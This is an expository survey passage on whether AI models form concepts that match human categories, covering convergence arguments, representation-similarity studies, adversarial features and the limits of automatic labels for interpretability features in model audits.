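In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah guessed that the successor of AlphaGo had abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the effort required to increase gradually as models improved. Hubinger suggested that the decline in Olah's curve might disappear if the overseer were a person assisted by AI. That would help only if the assistant could explain its findings to the person, or the person were willing to act on them without understanding them.

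### The convergence view

If Rosch and colleagues are right that attributes come in bundles and that categories follow them, a model that learns from the same world will probably find the same bundles. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a broader claim of this kind, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposed that most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, that this information corresponds to the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn to use roughly the same concepts. A balloon, for example, contains a huge number of molecules, each with its own position and speed, but someone across the room can predict most of what the balloon will do from its temperature, pressure and volume.

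Wentworth and David Lorell later gave a precise version. Take several observations, *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and a summary Λ. The summary is natural if the observations are independent of each other for anyone who knows Λ,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \Lambda)$$

and if one can still work out Λ after dropping any single observation. For 1,000 flips of a bent coin, the coin's bias is such a summary, at least approximately. The flips are independent given the bias, and any 999 of them give a good estimate of it. If two agents make the same predictions about the observations, and each has a summary that meets both conditions, then each summary determines the other. An auditor could then translate between them.

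Membership in the set of refund messages meets neither condition. A message in the set that has no change of tense and no price without a verb must contain two dates and a misspelt surname, so these properties are not independent given membership. And if a message belongs only because of its change of tense, an observer who overlooks that change cannot tell from the rest of the message that it belongs. Wentworth's hypothesis therefore provides no reason to expect a model to learn this set. The calculation by Bricken and colleagues did provide one, but for a network with too few neurons for the properties it had to represent. Olah also attributes confused concepts to low capacity. If these ideas are right, groupings like the refund messages should become rarer as models grow.

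However, the mathematical result applies only to agents that divide the world into the same observations and make the same predictions about them. The category utility scores had a similar weakness, since the best way to group the eight animals changed once the learner noticed diet and habitat. A language model can detect regularities in punctuation or word order that few readers would notice.

Some categories are probably more likely to converge than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay that discusses Wentworth's hypothesis, argues that advanced systems will probably keep human-like concepts of dogs, chairs and colours, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use. It argues that theoretical concepts are much less likely to converge. People have replaced their basic concepts of physics several times since ancient Greece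 but kept the concept of a dog, and a more capable system might replace the physics concepts again. Concepts made for a particular activity are also less likely to converge, since nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without chess. The concept that groups the refund messages would be of this kind if the model's training gave it some use for grouping them.

The best-known evidence for convergence compares models with each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Because images and text are different views of the same world, they conjecture that models trained only on images and models trained only on text will come to represent it in similar ways.

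To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item *i*, they listed its *k* = 10 nearest neighbours in the vision model's activations, *A*(*i*), and in the language model's, *B*(*i*). The score for the item is the share of neighbours on both lists:

$$s_i = \frac{|A(i) \cap B(i)|}{k}$$

Language models that were never trained on images partly match vision models in which things they treat as alike. The match is closer for more capable language models, which had higher average scores.

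Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) have since questioned these measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* showed that model size alone can raise similarity scores. With a fixed number of samples, some measures give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, measures of overall similarity largely lost their upward trend. Different models still tended to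 place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match across models.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out that among only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of that size, but only 0.8% in a set of 15 million, which is still well above chance. The overlap between models of the same type was much more stable as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions close the gap.

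*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some compare which items are neighbours and others compare distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the correction by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove the upward trend, because it adjusts the best match over all layers. On that account, overall convergence remains an open question. Barez and colleagues distinguish the claim that models develop similar algorithms, which recurring features and circuits support, from the claim that their internal representations converge, which has less support.

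For audits, agreement between models is only indirect evidence, because two models could share a concept that no person has, as Pierucci and colleagues note. Two models can also disagree even though people have words for the groupings each one uses. In one illustration by Koepke and colleagues, a vision model matches a picture of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with other captions about the same model of car.

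*Reality and Practice*, a response to Huh and colleagues, accepts that models converge but argues that the mathematics identifies only how often things occur together in the data. *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes that models converge on the statistics of the human-scale world, not on objective reality. Auditors might welcome that, since people learned their categories in the same world, but models trained on a different kind of data could learn different categories.

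Another reason to expect language models to share human concepts is that people wrote most of their training text. A strong version of this argument holds that learning a language means learning the categories its speakers recognise. Developers then train the model further on human instructions and ratings, which also depend on human categories. Pierucci and colleagues agree that M and H should overlap substantially for these reasons.

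The argument explains why M contains many human concepts, but an audit fails because of the other concepts in M. Training a model to predict text rewards any distinction that improves prediction, including ones that speakers never make. The training text also includes log files and other machine output. A model that predicts what people write about trees has to represent what people take to be a tree, including their mistakes, but it may use a different concept to predict how a forest grows.

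Hewitt and colleagues reject the idea that scale will close the gap. They grant that the overlap has grown quickly as models have gone from barely writing a paragraph to writing poetry and code. But they think the gap seemed to narrow because machines were approaching human ability, and that machines that surpass people will widen it again. They also point to inputs that models and people respond to completely differently, such as a prompt where changing one meaningless word drastically alters the model's answer.

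Their point about superhuman machines relies on the assumption that greater ability requires different concepts, which is not always true. A calculator multiplies faster than any person without using an unfamiliar concept. The meaningless words are better evidence here, because the model demonstrably depends on something that readers ignore. But they do not show that the model has a concept people lack, because it may react to each word for a separate reason.

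### The tool view

People regularly describe categories they have no word for. Barsalou's students had no noun for things to take from one's home during a fire, but given the phrase, they could list members and agree on which were typical. Hewitt and colleagues reject the tool view but state its reasoning fairly: people often extend their knowledge with a longer description instead of a new word, so auditors need only a method for translating machine concepts into ordinary language. Natural language autoencoders are an attempt at such a method.

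The tool view also draws support from features that researchers found first and named later. Some neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond when one side of a small image patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues described these neurons in *Zoom In* (2020) and called them high-low frequency detectors, because fine detail has a high spatial frequency and smooth areas have a low one. Researchers might have guessed that an image model would detect curves, but they would hardly have put this pattern on a list of concepts to test. Olah and colleagues found it by inspecting the network. They saw that the neurons came in families with different orientations, and proposed that they help to find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background.

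A network had thus learned a category that people had no common word for but that a short phrase could explain. Olah similarly said that image models in general have abstractions people do not anticipate until they have spent a lot of time studying the models, and that he had learned more than he needed to know about telling dog breeds apart.

Still, high-low frequency detectors are an easy case. Researchers could look at images that activate them, both halves of the pattern were already familiar, and a single contrast covers every example. Describing a feature for the refund messages would require a list of alternatives. The selection problem that Pierucci and colleagues describe also applies, because a feature that nobody could describe would not have become a well-known example.

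The most ambitious version of the tool view is that a network can be translated completely into code that people can read. According to Hubinger's summary, Olah thought researchers could in principle do this faithfully, though the code might be as long as that of an entire operating system. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, suggested a working test of faithfulness: replacing the network with the readable version should not change final accuracy. That test could easily miss the refund fault, which affects 0.3% of messages, or about three in a test set of 1,000.

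A complete translation is also not the same as understanding. Hewitt and colleagues recall that biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still do not have a meaningful understanding of how its nervous system works. Filan made a related point about the human brain. Neuroscientists struggle to recover human concepts from its wiring and chemistry, even though people understand those concepts easily. This objection also supports the tool view, because people who hold that view expect that a tool can fail to recover even an ordinary concept.

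Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, but object that long descriptions are awkward to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". An auditor would have similar trouble reporting that the refund fault is worse for new customers, or that it disappears when the customer writes in French, if each statement had to repeat the whole list of conditions. Replacing the list with a serial number would shorten the statements, but a new reader would not know what the number meant.

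Long descriptions are also hard to find. An auditor with a list of 1,000 simple properties can test them one by one. But the refund set depends on four properties, and there are about 41 billion ways to choose four from 1,000, before deciding which to join with "and" and which with "or". An auditor who already has the right description can check it in an afternoon, but one who doesn't needs a tool that starts from the model's activations and works towards a description.

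Unsupervised tools also have biases. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which SAE features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. The features also depended heavily on how the researchers had set up the SAE. An auditor using an unsupervised tool may therefore find a feature that is easy to name but that the model hardly uses, and miss the computation that causes the fault.

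Hewitt and colleagues concede that long descriptions are possible, and Pierucci and colleagues concede that a finite network has no strictly indescribable states. Much of the remaining dispute is about the time and effort that description takes. Someone with unlimited time could understand a category that takes three paragraphs to describe, but it may never appear in an audit report. People who hold the tool view can answer that language models now write and read descriptions far faster than people do. Whether that is enough depends on how long the descriptions have to be, which nobody can settle by argument.

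### Questions that divide the views

The convergence view is the easiest to test, at least for everyday objects, by checking whether models sort them as people do and whether more capable models match people better. If Olah is right, the match should improve at first and later get worse as capability increases. A good match on dogs and chairs would not show whether models and people also agree on theoretical and specialised categories.

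An open question is how much of a model's behaviour depends on examples that a feature's label does not fit. The tool view gains support if a better labeller can cover those examples with a phrase about as long as the original label, and the limit view does if every accurate label turns into a long list.

If missing words hide behaviour, an auditor whose language has the relevant word should find things that others overlook. On the tool view, a phrase would work nearly as well as a single word.

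Any current method of describing a model's internal state in text loses some of it. The views differ on whether the loss will keep shrinking as the methods improve, or whether even the best methods will miss something that affects the model's behaviour.

Auditors may miss a behaviour because it is hard to name or because their tool did not detect it. Auditing experiments can help distinguish these causes only if some of the planted behaviours are hard to name.

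## How closely model categories match human ones

Researchers have tested whether models sort things as people do by giving them the words and pictures that psychologists use with human participants. Models mostly agree with people about which everyday objects belong together. They agree less about how typical an object is of its category, broad groupings such as animals, and abstract concepts. Nearly all of these studies use items that people had already sorted and named, so they are poorly suited to finding concepts that only machines have.

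### Clusters and typicality in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared human categories with the internal representations of more than 40 language models, most with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. For the human categories, they combined data from three classic studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, giving 1,049 items in 34 categories, with human ratings of how typical each item is. For each model, they used the input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for words before the model has processed any context, and the activations at every later layer when the word appeared in a neutral sentence such as "This is a chair."

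They grouped the items with k-means, a procedure that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the average of its own cluster. They set the number of clusters equal to the number of human categories. To compare the two groupings, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). If *U* is the human grouping and *V* the model's, its usual form is

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V) - E[I(U;V)]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(U)+H(V)\right] - E[I(U;V)]}$$

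Here *H* is the uncertainty about which group an item belongs to, and *I*(*U*;*V*) is how much knowing the item's group in the other grouping reduces that uncertainty. *E* is the reduction expected by chance for groups of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

AMI corrects for chance, so it can be much lower than the share of items in the right group. Suppose a model has to separate four birds from four mammals and swaps one bird with one mammal. Six of the eight animals are in the right group, but the AMI is only 0.08, because nearly half of all random divisions into two groups of four do at least as well. The correction is much smaller with hundreds of items.

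All the models matched human categories better than chance. Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and larger models were not consistently better on the English words. In one model they followed through training, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and improved slowly after that.

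The figure of 0.45 is doubtful, because the paper's detailed results for input embeddings contain no value above 0.29. The figure for the best layer may be slightly too high, because the best of many layers can score well by luck, as Gröger and colleagues had pointed out. With this many items, though, luck probably adds little.

Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the order of these similarities with the order of human typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. BERT-large reached 0.38 on one dataset, and Word2Vec's correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.44. Word2Vec is a 2013 method that gives each word a single list of numbers. These figures come from input embeddings, and the correlations were generally weaker at the layer that separated the categories best. Shani and colleagues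 conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. A low correlation shows only that one distance does not follow typicality. The model uses the same input embedding of "bird" for every use of the word, and it may work out how typical a robin is only in later layers. The test at the best layer partly addresses this, but that layer was best at telling categories apart, which is a different task from ranking their members. A model could also store typicality along a direction that this distance barely reflects. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, 2025) reports that earlier studies that looked for typicality effects in language models generally found them.

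Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They measure the complexity of a grouping of *N* items with a formula equivalent to

$$\mathrm{Complexity} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N}{n_k}$$

where *nₖ* is the number of items in cluster *k*. For eight items in two clusters of four, each cluster contributes ½ × log₂ 2, or half a bit. The total is 1 bit, which is what it takes to say which of the two clusters an item is in. A single cluster of eight has a complexity of 0 bits, and eight clusters of one have 3. To this they add the distortion, which is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the average of its cluster. A lower total means a more efficient grouping, and the models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories.

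This comparison favours the models from the start. Complexity depends only on cluster sizes. Dividing the eight animals used earlier to illustrate category utility into feathered and furred gives 1 bit, and so does dividing them into large and small. When groupings have similar cluster sizes, nearly all of the difference between them must come from distortion. Distortion depends on distances in the model's own representation, and k-means forms clusters that keep those distances small. Human categories would almost certainly do worse on this measure even if people and models compressed information equally.

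The design also cannot reveal a machine-only concept, because every item is on the list for belonging to a human category and the comparison allowed only as many clusters as there are human categories. A model that also grouped the words by spelling, or by the kind of website that mentions them, would still get a high score if the human categories separated the words more strongly. The refund messages could not appear, since the list contains only words for things like chairs and robins. An AMI of 0.55 leaves considerable disagreement, but the score alone does not show whether a cluster that mixes birds with tools is an error or follows a consistent rule.

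### Basic-level names

People usually call a picture of a beagle "dog", which is the basic-level name. Sawyer and colleagues tested whether two vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, also prefer basic-level names. They showed the models 50 pictures from each of 565 everyday categories and asked them to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. They counted an answer as basic-level if it contained the dataset's name for the category. Llama 3.2 Vision used that name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%.

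Basic-level names fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo when the models were told to name the kind of expert who would know about the object and to answer as that expert. Human experts also use basic-level names less often in their own field, but Tanaka and Taylor found a much larger change in dog and bird experts. Some of the fall in the models may not be an effect of expertise. The expert prompt made them write an introduction first, and because answer length was capped, some answers may have ended before they reached the object's name.

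The scoring also makes it hard to compare the models' preference for basic-level names with people's. The students in Rosch and colleagues' study gave basic-level names almost every time. The models' scores of 60% and 52% are probably too low, because synonyms, broader names and wrong names all counted as not basic-level.

Better scoring would still only show which words the models use. They learned to describe pictures from text that people wrote, and people mostly write "dog". A model could write "dog" while relying internally on much finer groupings or ones that cut across breeds. Agreement on names is therefore useful to an auditor who reads the model's answers, but less useful to one who studies its activations.

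### Abstract concepts

Concrete concepts such as dogs and chairs are probably the easiest to match, as the convergence view suggests. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied abstract concepts such as justice and theory. They asked 21 language models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment. Another language model sorted the answers into four types: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations.

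The first experiment tested whether models and people gave each type of answer for the same nouns. For example, if people mention feelings more often for one noun than for another, a model that matches them should do the same. Averaged over the four types, the best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.26 and 0.30, and larger models were not reliably better. Models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. They also agreed with each other much more than with people. A second experiment with different nouns and types gave similar results, with a best score of 0.37 against 0.92 for people.

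The models did much better when the researchers named the dimensions. When rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality and sound, the best model scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 for people. Larger models did better on this task. For the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human level when rating and only 31.8% when listing properties. In two small Gemma models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found SAE features that correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8 on most dimensions. They call this analysis exploratory.

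The models therefore seem to have much of the information behind the human ratings but use it differently when not asked for it. An auditor who tests for a named concept may see the model's most human-like behaviour and overestimate how much the concept guides its ordinary behaviour. However, the difference need not involve unfamiliar concepts. The models answered in ordinary words and their answers fitted the researchers' four types, so the difference was mainly in how much weight each type received.

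*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) also found that the match depends on the task. Similarities derived from a model's lists of features explained 89% of the variation in similarities derived from people's lists. The model's direct comparisons of pairs of things explained only 32%.

### Choosing the odd one out

Researchers can also study how people group objects without mentioning categories. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and chooses the one least like the other two. If people repeatedly group a lemon with a canary and reject a spade, colour probably matters to them. A statistical method can derive a set of dimensions from millions of such choices and score each object on every dimension.

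*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) draws on 4.7 million human choices among 1,854 objects and a similar number from two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, the number an earlier study had found for people. Of these, 31 from ChatGPT and 42 from Gemini had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension.

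Several of the dimensions found only in the models are easy to name, such as vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats. People have these concepts too, but their choices seem to depend more on broader groupings such as food. The dimensions found only in people include red, black and tubular shapes. ChatGPT's lack of colour dimensions fits the finding that gives Xu, Peng and colleagues' 2025 paper its title, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

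Of the 66 dimensions in each set, a single label could clearly explain 60 of ChatGPT's, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones. The rest are more interesting for audits, but a dimension that is hard to interpret may be a mixture of ordinary concepts, and four of the human dimensions were hard to interpret too.

The 66 dimensions account for about nine-tenths of the predictable part of people's choices above chance, but only about three-quarters for either model. For people, the dimensions predicted 64.1% of new choices, and the best possible prediction, given how often people's answers vary, would be about 67.2%. The figures were 63.4% and 73.8% for Gemini, and 56.7% and 65.1% for ChatGPT. Guessing gives 33.3%. The consistent but unexplained part of the models' choices could reflect machine-only concepts, but researchers designed the method for human judgements, and it may suit them better.

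A model dimension that matches a human one can also differ from it in ways that aren't clear from its name. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They used the similarity of the network's activations to calculate which of three pictures it would choose as the odd one out. The network's overall pattern of similarities correlated with the human pattern at 0.55. People relied mostly on what the objects were, while the network relied more on how they looked.

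One of the network's dimensions appeared to represent animals, as one of the human dimensions did. But the network gave low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to some pictures of cages and mesh, possibly because cages often appear in photographs of animals. Mahner and colleagues had checked the dimensions in the usual ways, by making heatmaps of the parts of a picture that mattered, generating pictures that strongly activated each dimension, and changing colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results largely agreed with the labels. The mismatch appeared only when they looked for pictures that scored high on one dimension and low on the other. The network and people also often made the same choice for different reasons, so agreement in behaviour is weak evidence that they use the same concept.

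How well models match people also depends on how broad the categories are. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected three kinds of human choices. Some were among three broadly different things, some were among three things from the same category, and the rest tested the boundary between categories. The table compares several vision models with the level of agreement among people. Guessing again gives 33%.

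| Type of choice | Original models | After training on human judgements | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The best original models matched people at category boundaries about as well as people matched each other. This is unsurprising for classifiers, which are trained to separate named categories. When the things being compared were broadly different, the weakest model was barely better than chance at matching people. One classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

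Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained the models to imitate human similarity judgements. The lizards moved closer to other animals, and when comparing broadly different things, the models matched the average human choice more closely than individual people agreed with each other. The training also helped in 32 of 40 tests in which a model had to recognise classes after seeing one example of each. This supports part of the convergence view, because human groupings seem to capture something useful about the world. But the models had not learned these groupings well from their original training.

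Making models larger may not be enough to bring their categories closer to human ones. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of vision models had essentially no effect on how well they matched human similarity judgements, while the training data and objective mattered much more. Training on human judgements might not remove a model's other groupings either. For example, it could move lizards closer to other animals while the model still represented the textures that lizards share with plants.

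### Convex regions in networks

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether categories fill convex regions of a network's activation space, as Gärdenfors proposed for natural human concepts. They took two inputs that the network assigned to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activations. They ran these points through the remaining layers and counted how many stayed in the class, giving the pair a score of 1 if all ten did.

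Straight lines may be the wrong paths if the activations lie on a curved surface, so the researchers also used a graph. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest route between two members of a class, and calculated what proportion of the points on that route belonged to the class. Random labels give a graph score of about one divided by the number of classes, or 0.05 for 20 classes.

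Networks for photographs, speech, text, movement data and images of blood cells all scored well above the random level on both tests, and further training on the labels generally raised their scores. Classes that filled more convex regions before this training were somewhat easier for the network to recognise afterwards, with correlations of 0.22 for the graph test and 0.24 for the straight-line test.

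Human categories therefore tend to form fairly compact regions in these networks. However, people supplied the labels in all five areas, and convexity does not distinguish human categories from machine-only ones. At the last layer, every class must score perfectly on the straight-line test, because the network chooses the class with the highest linear score. This holds even for classes with no human meaning. If the refund model used a simple linear rule to pick out its 300 problem messages, they would also fill a convex region at that layer. An auditor would need to know which messages to test before learning anything about them from convexity.

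### Useful patterns that people do not notice

The clearest evidence that networks use groupings people do not make comes from older work on image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer about a picture. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and many had treated such errors as a flaw in how classifiers learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes often affect patterns that help predict the right answer.

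They defined this precisely for a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* assigns a number to each picture *x*. It is useful if the number tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$E[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging change δ of at most a small size ε:

$$E\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

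A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but a change too small for people to notice can make it predict the wrong label.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong. They started with a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including dogs, cats, frogs and ships. For each photograph, they picked another class, changed the pixels slightly until an existing classifier chose that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

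The small changes carried information the network could use. With new classes picked at random, it classified 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class moved to the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would then call real dogs frogs, but this one still classified 44% of the ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned from something other than what people see in the pictures.

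Later work narrowed this conclusion. In a discussion of the paper published the same year, Gabriel Goh showed that some information from robust features had leaked into the version with random labels, though much less into the stricter version. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just flaws. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness for networks trained by methods other than classification with labels. This fits the expectation that concepts made for a particular activity are less likely to converge.

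People may also be slightly sensitive to these patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed participants two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version altered to make a classifier label it a cat.

The original result still shows that a network can sort pictures by patterns that people do not notice and have no name for. A list of visible concepts would leave out part of what the classifier uses. But the researchers found the patterns without naming them, by changing the pixels, training another network and measuring what it learned. Their method relied on changes that people could not see, whereas a reader of the refund messages can easily see the dates, misspellings and changes of tense but has no reason to group them.

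The language-model studies described here tested named objects, familiar abstract nouns and classes that people had labelled. None started with a set of things that a model treats as alike and then checked whether people have a category for it. The closest matches were at the boundaries of named categories, which supporters of both the convergence view and the limit view would expect. The studies also did not test Olah's prediction of a later decline, because they did not follow models past the point where they sort things better than people do. It remains unknown how many other groupings models use and how often these cause unwanted behaviour.

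## What labels drawn from typical examples leave out

An SAE feature can respond to a grouping that nobody has named, and whether an auditor notices it depends on the feature's label. A language model usually writes that label after reading only the inputs that activate the feature most. Inputs that activate it less strongly can be quite different.

### How a language model labels a feature

Most automatic labelling follows a procedure that researchers at OpenAI published in 2023. They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a label describing what they had in common. A model then used the label to estimate how active the neuron would be on each token (a word or part of a word) in other passages. The label's score was the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's real activity. Most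 labels scored poorly. According to Feldhus and Kopf, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

Researchers now use the same procedure for SAE features, often with a simpler test in which a model uses the label to predict which of several texts activate the feature. Many still show the labeller only the strongest examples. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a feature most, describes the feature and scores how interpretable it is. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the labeller reads the five strongest examples, and another model checks the label on 100 other strong examples.

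Drawing a label from typical examples is like describing a category by its prototypes. Someone who has seen only robins, sparrows and finches might describe birds as small animals that sing and fly. That description fits every bird they have seen but leaves out penguins, and testing it on more songbirds and a few fish would not reveal the omission.

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens. Of the 100 that activate it most strongly, 95 concern coffee, so a labeller that reads only those 100 calls the feature "coffee". But only 40% of the other 9,900 concern coffee, so the label fits just 4,055 of the 10,000 tokens, or about 41%. If the feature causes unwanted behaviour on some of the other 5,945, an auditor who relies on the label will not report it.

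Strong activations probably matter more than weak ones, but this changes the result only slightly. If the feature is ten times as active on the top 100 tokens as on the rest, those tokens still contribute only 9% of its total activity, and coffee accounts for 45% of the total. A test that mixes strong examples with random text would not reveal the problem, because the label "coffee" fits nearly all of the strong examples and almost none of the random ones.

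The feature is evidence for the limit view only if the model treats the other 5,945 tokens alike for a reason that people cannot easily describe. They may instead all concern other hot drinks, in which case the label "hot drinks" would cover every token and the labeller did a poor job. Or they may belong to several ordinary concepts that the SAE failed to separate.

### Early evidence from neurons

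Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the sentences that activate a neuron most can suggest a different label in each collection of text. They read the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated events, such as an air battle and a record contract. In the top sentences from novels, people took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Across four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

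Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top sentences for neurons in BERT with the top sentences for random directions in its activations. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly drawn sentences. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a direction picked at random, so a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence that a model uses the concept the examples suggest. The researchers explain the result partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space.

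In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 labels chosen at random from OpenAI's best, those with scores of at least 0.8. They generated sentences containing words or phrases that fitted each label, and searched a large body of text for other words and phrases that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neurons. The 50% figure corresponds to the 41% in the coffee example.

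The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The score reveals the mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5%. Among the 300 labels, those with higher original scores were no more accurate on the new test.

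The lead researcher on OpenAI's paper about SAEs for GPT-4 has warned that many people overrate how well SAE features can be explained, even though SAEs were supposed to give cleaner features than neurons. By this researcher's standard, a label explains a feature only if it predicts both when the feature is active and when it is not. One neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop" but was inactive on most uses of it, because it actually responded to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop". A short label could describe that neuron, but other features fire on some words in financial news and not on others, for no reason the team could find. Features also commonly have very coherent top examples and incoherent weaker ones.

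The same researcher proposed a demanding test that replaces the activity of every feature with what its label predicts, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. The researcher forecast that nearly all existing SAEs would do terribly on this test, which takes a lot of computation to run.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Meta's language model Llama 3.1, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. One feature was labeled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". It seems to respond to the token "coff". When given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally went on to write about a coffin. When the researchers strongly suppressed the feature, the model used words such as "casket" instead.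 Someone who suppressed this feature to stop the model from discussing coffee would also change how it writes about funerals.

Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled as being about Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". One labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on the exposure of a photograph. Another, labelled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, did not fire on the word "coffee" alone. It fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. A feature labelled as being about climate change fired on about 97% of all tokens.

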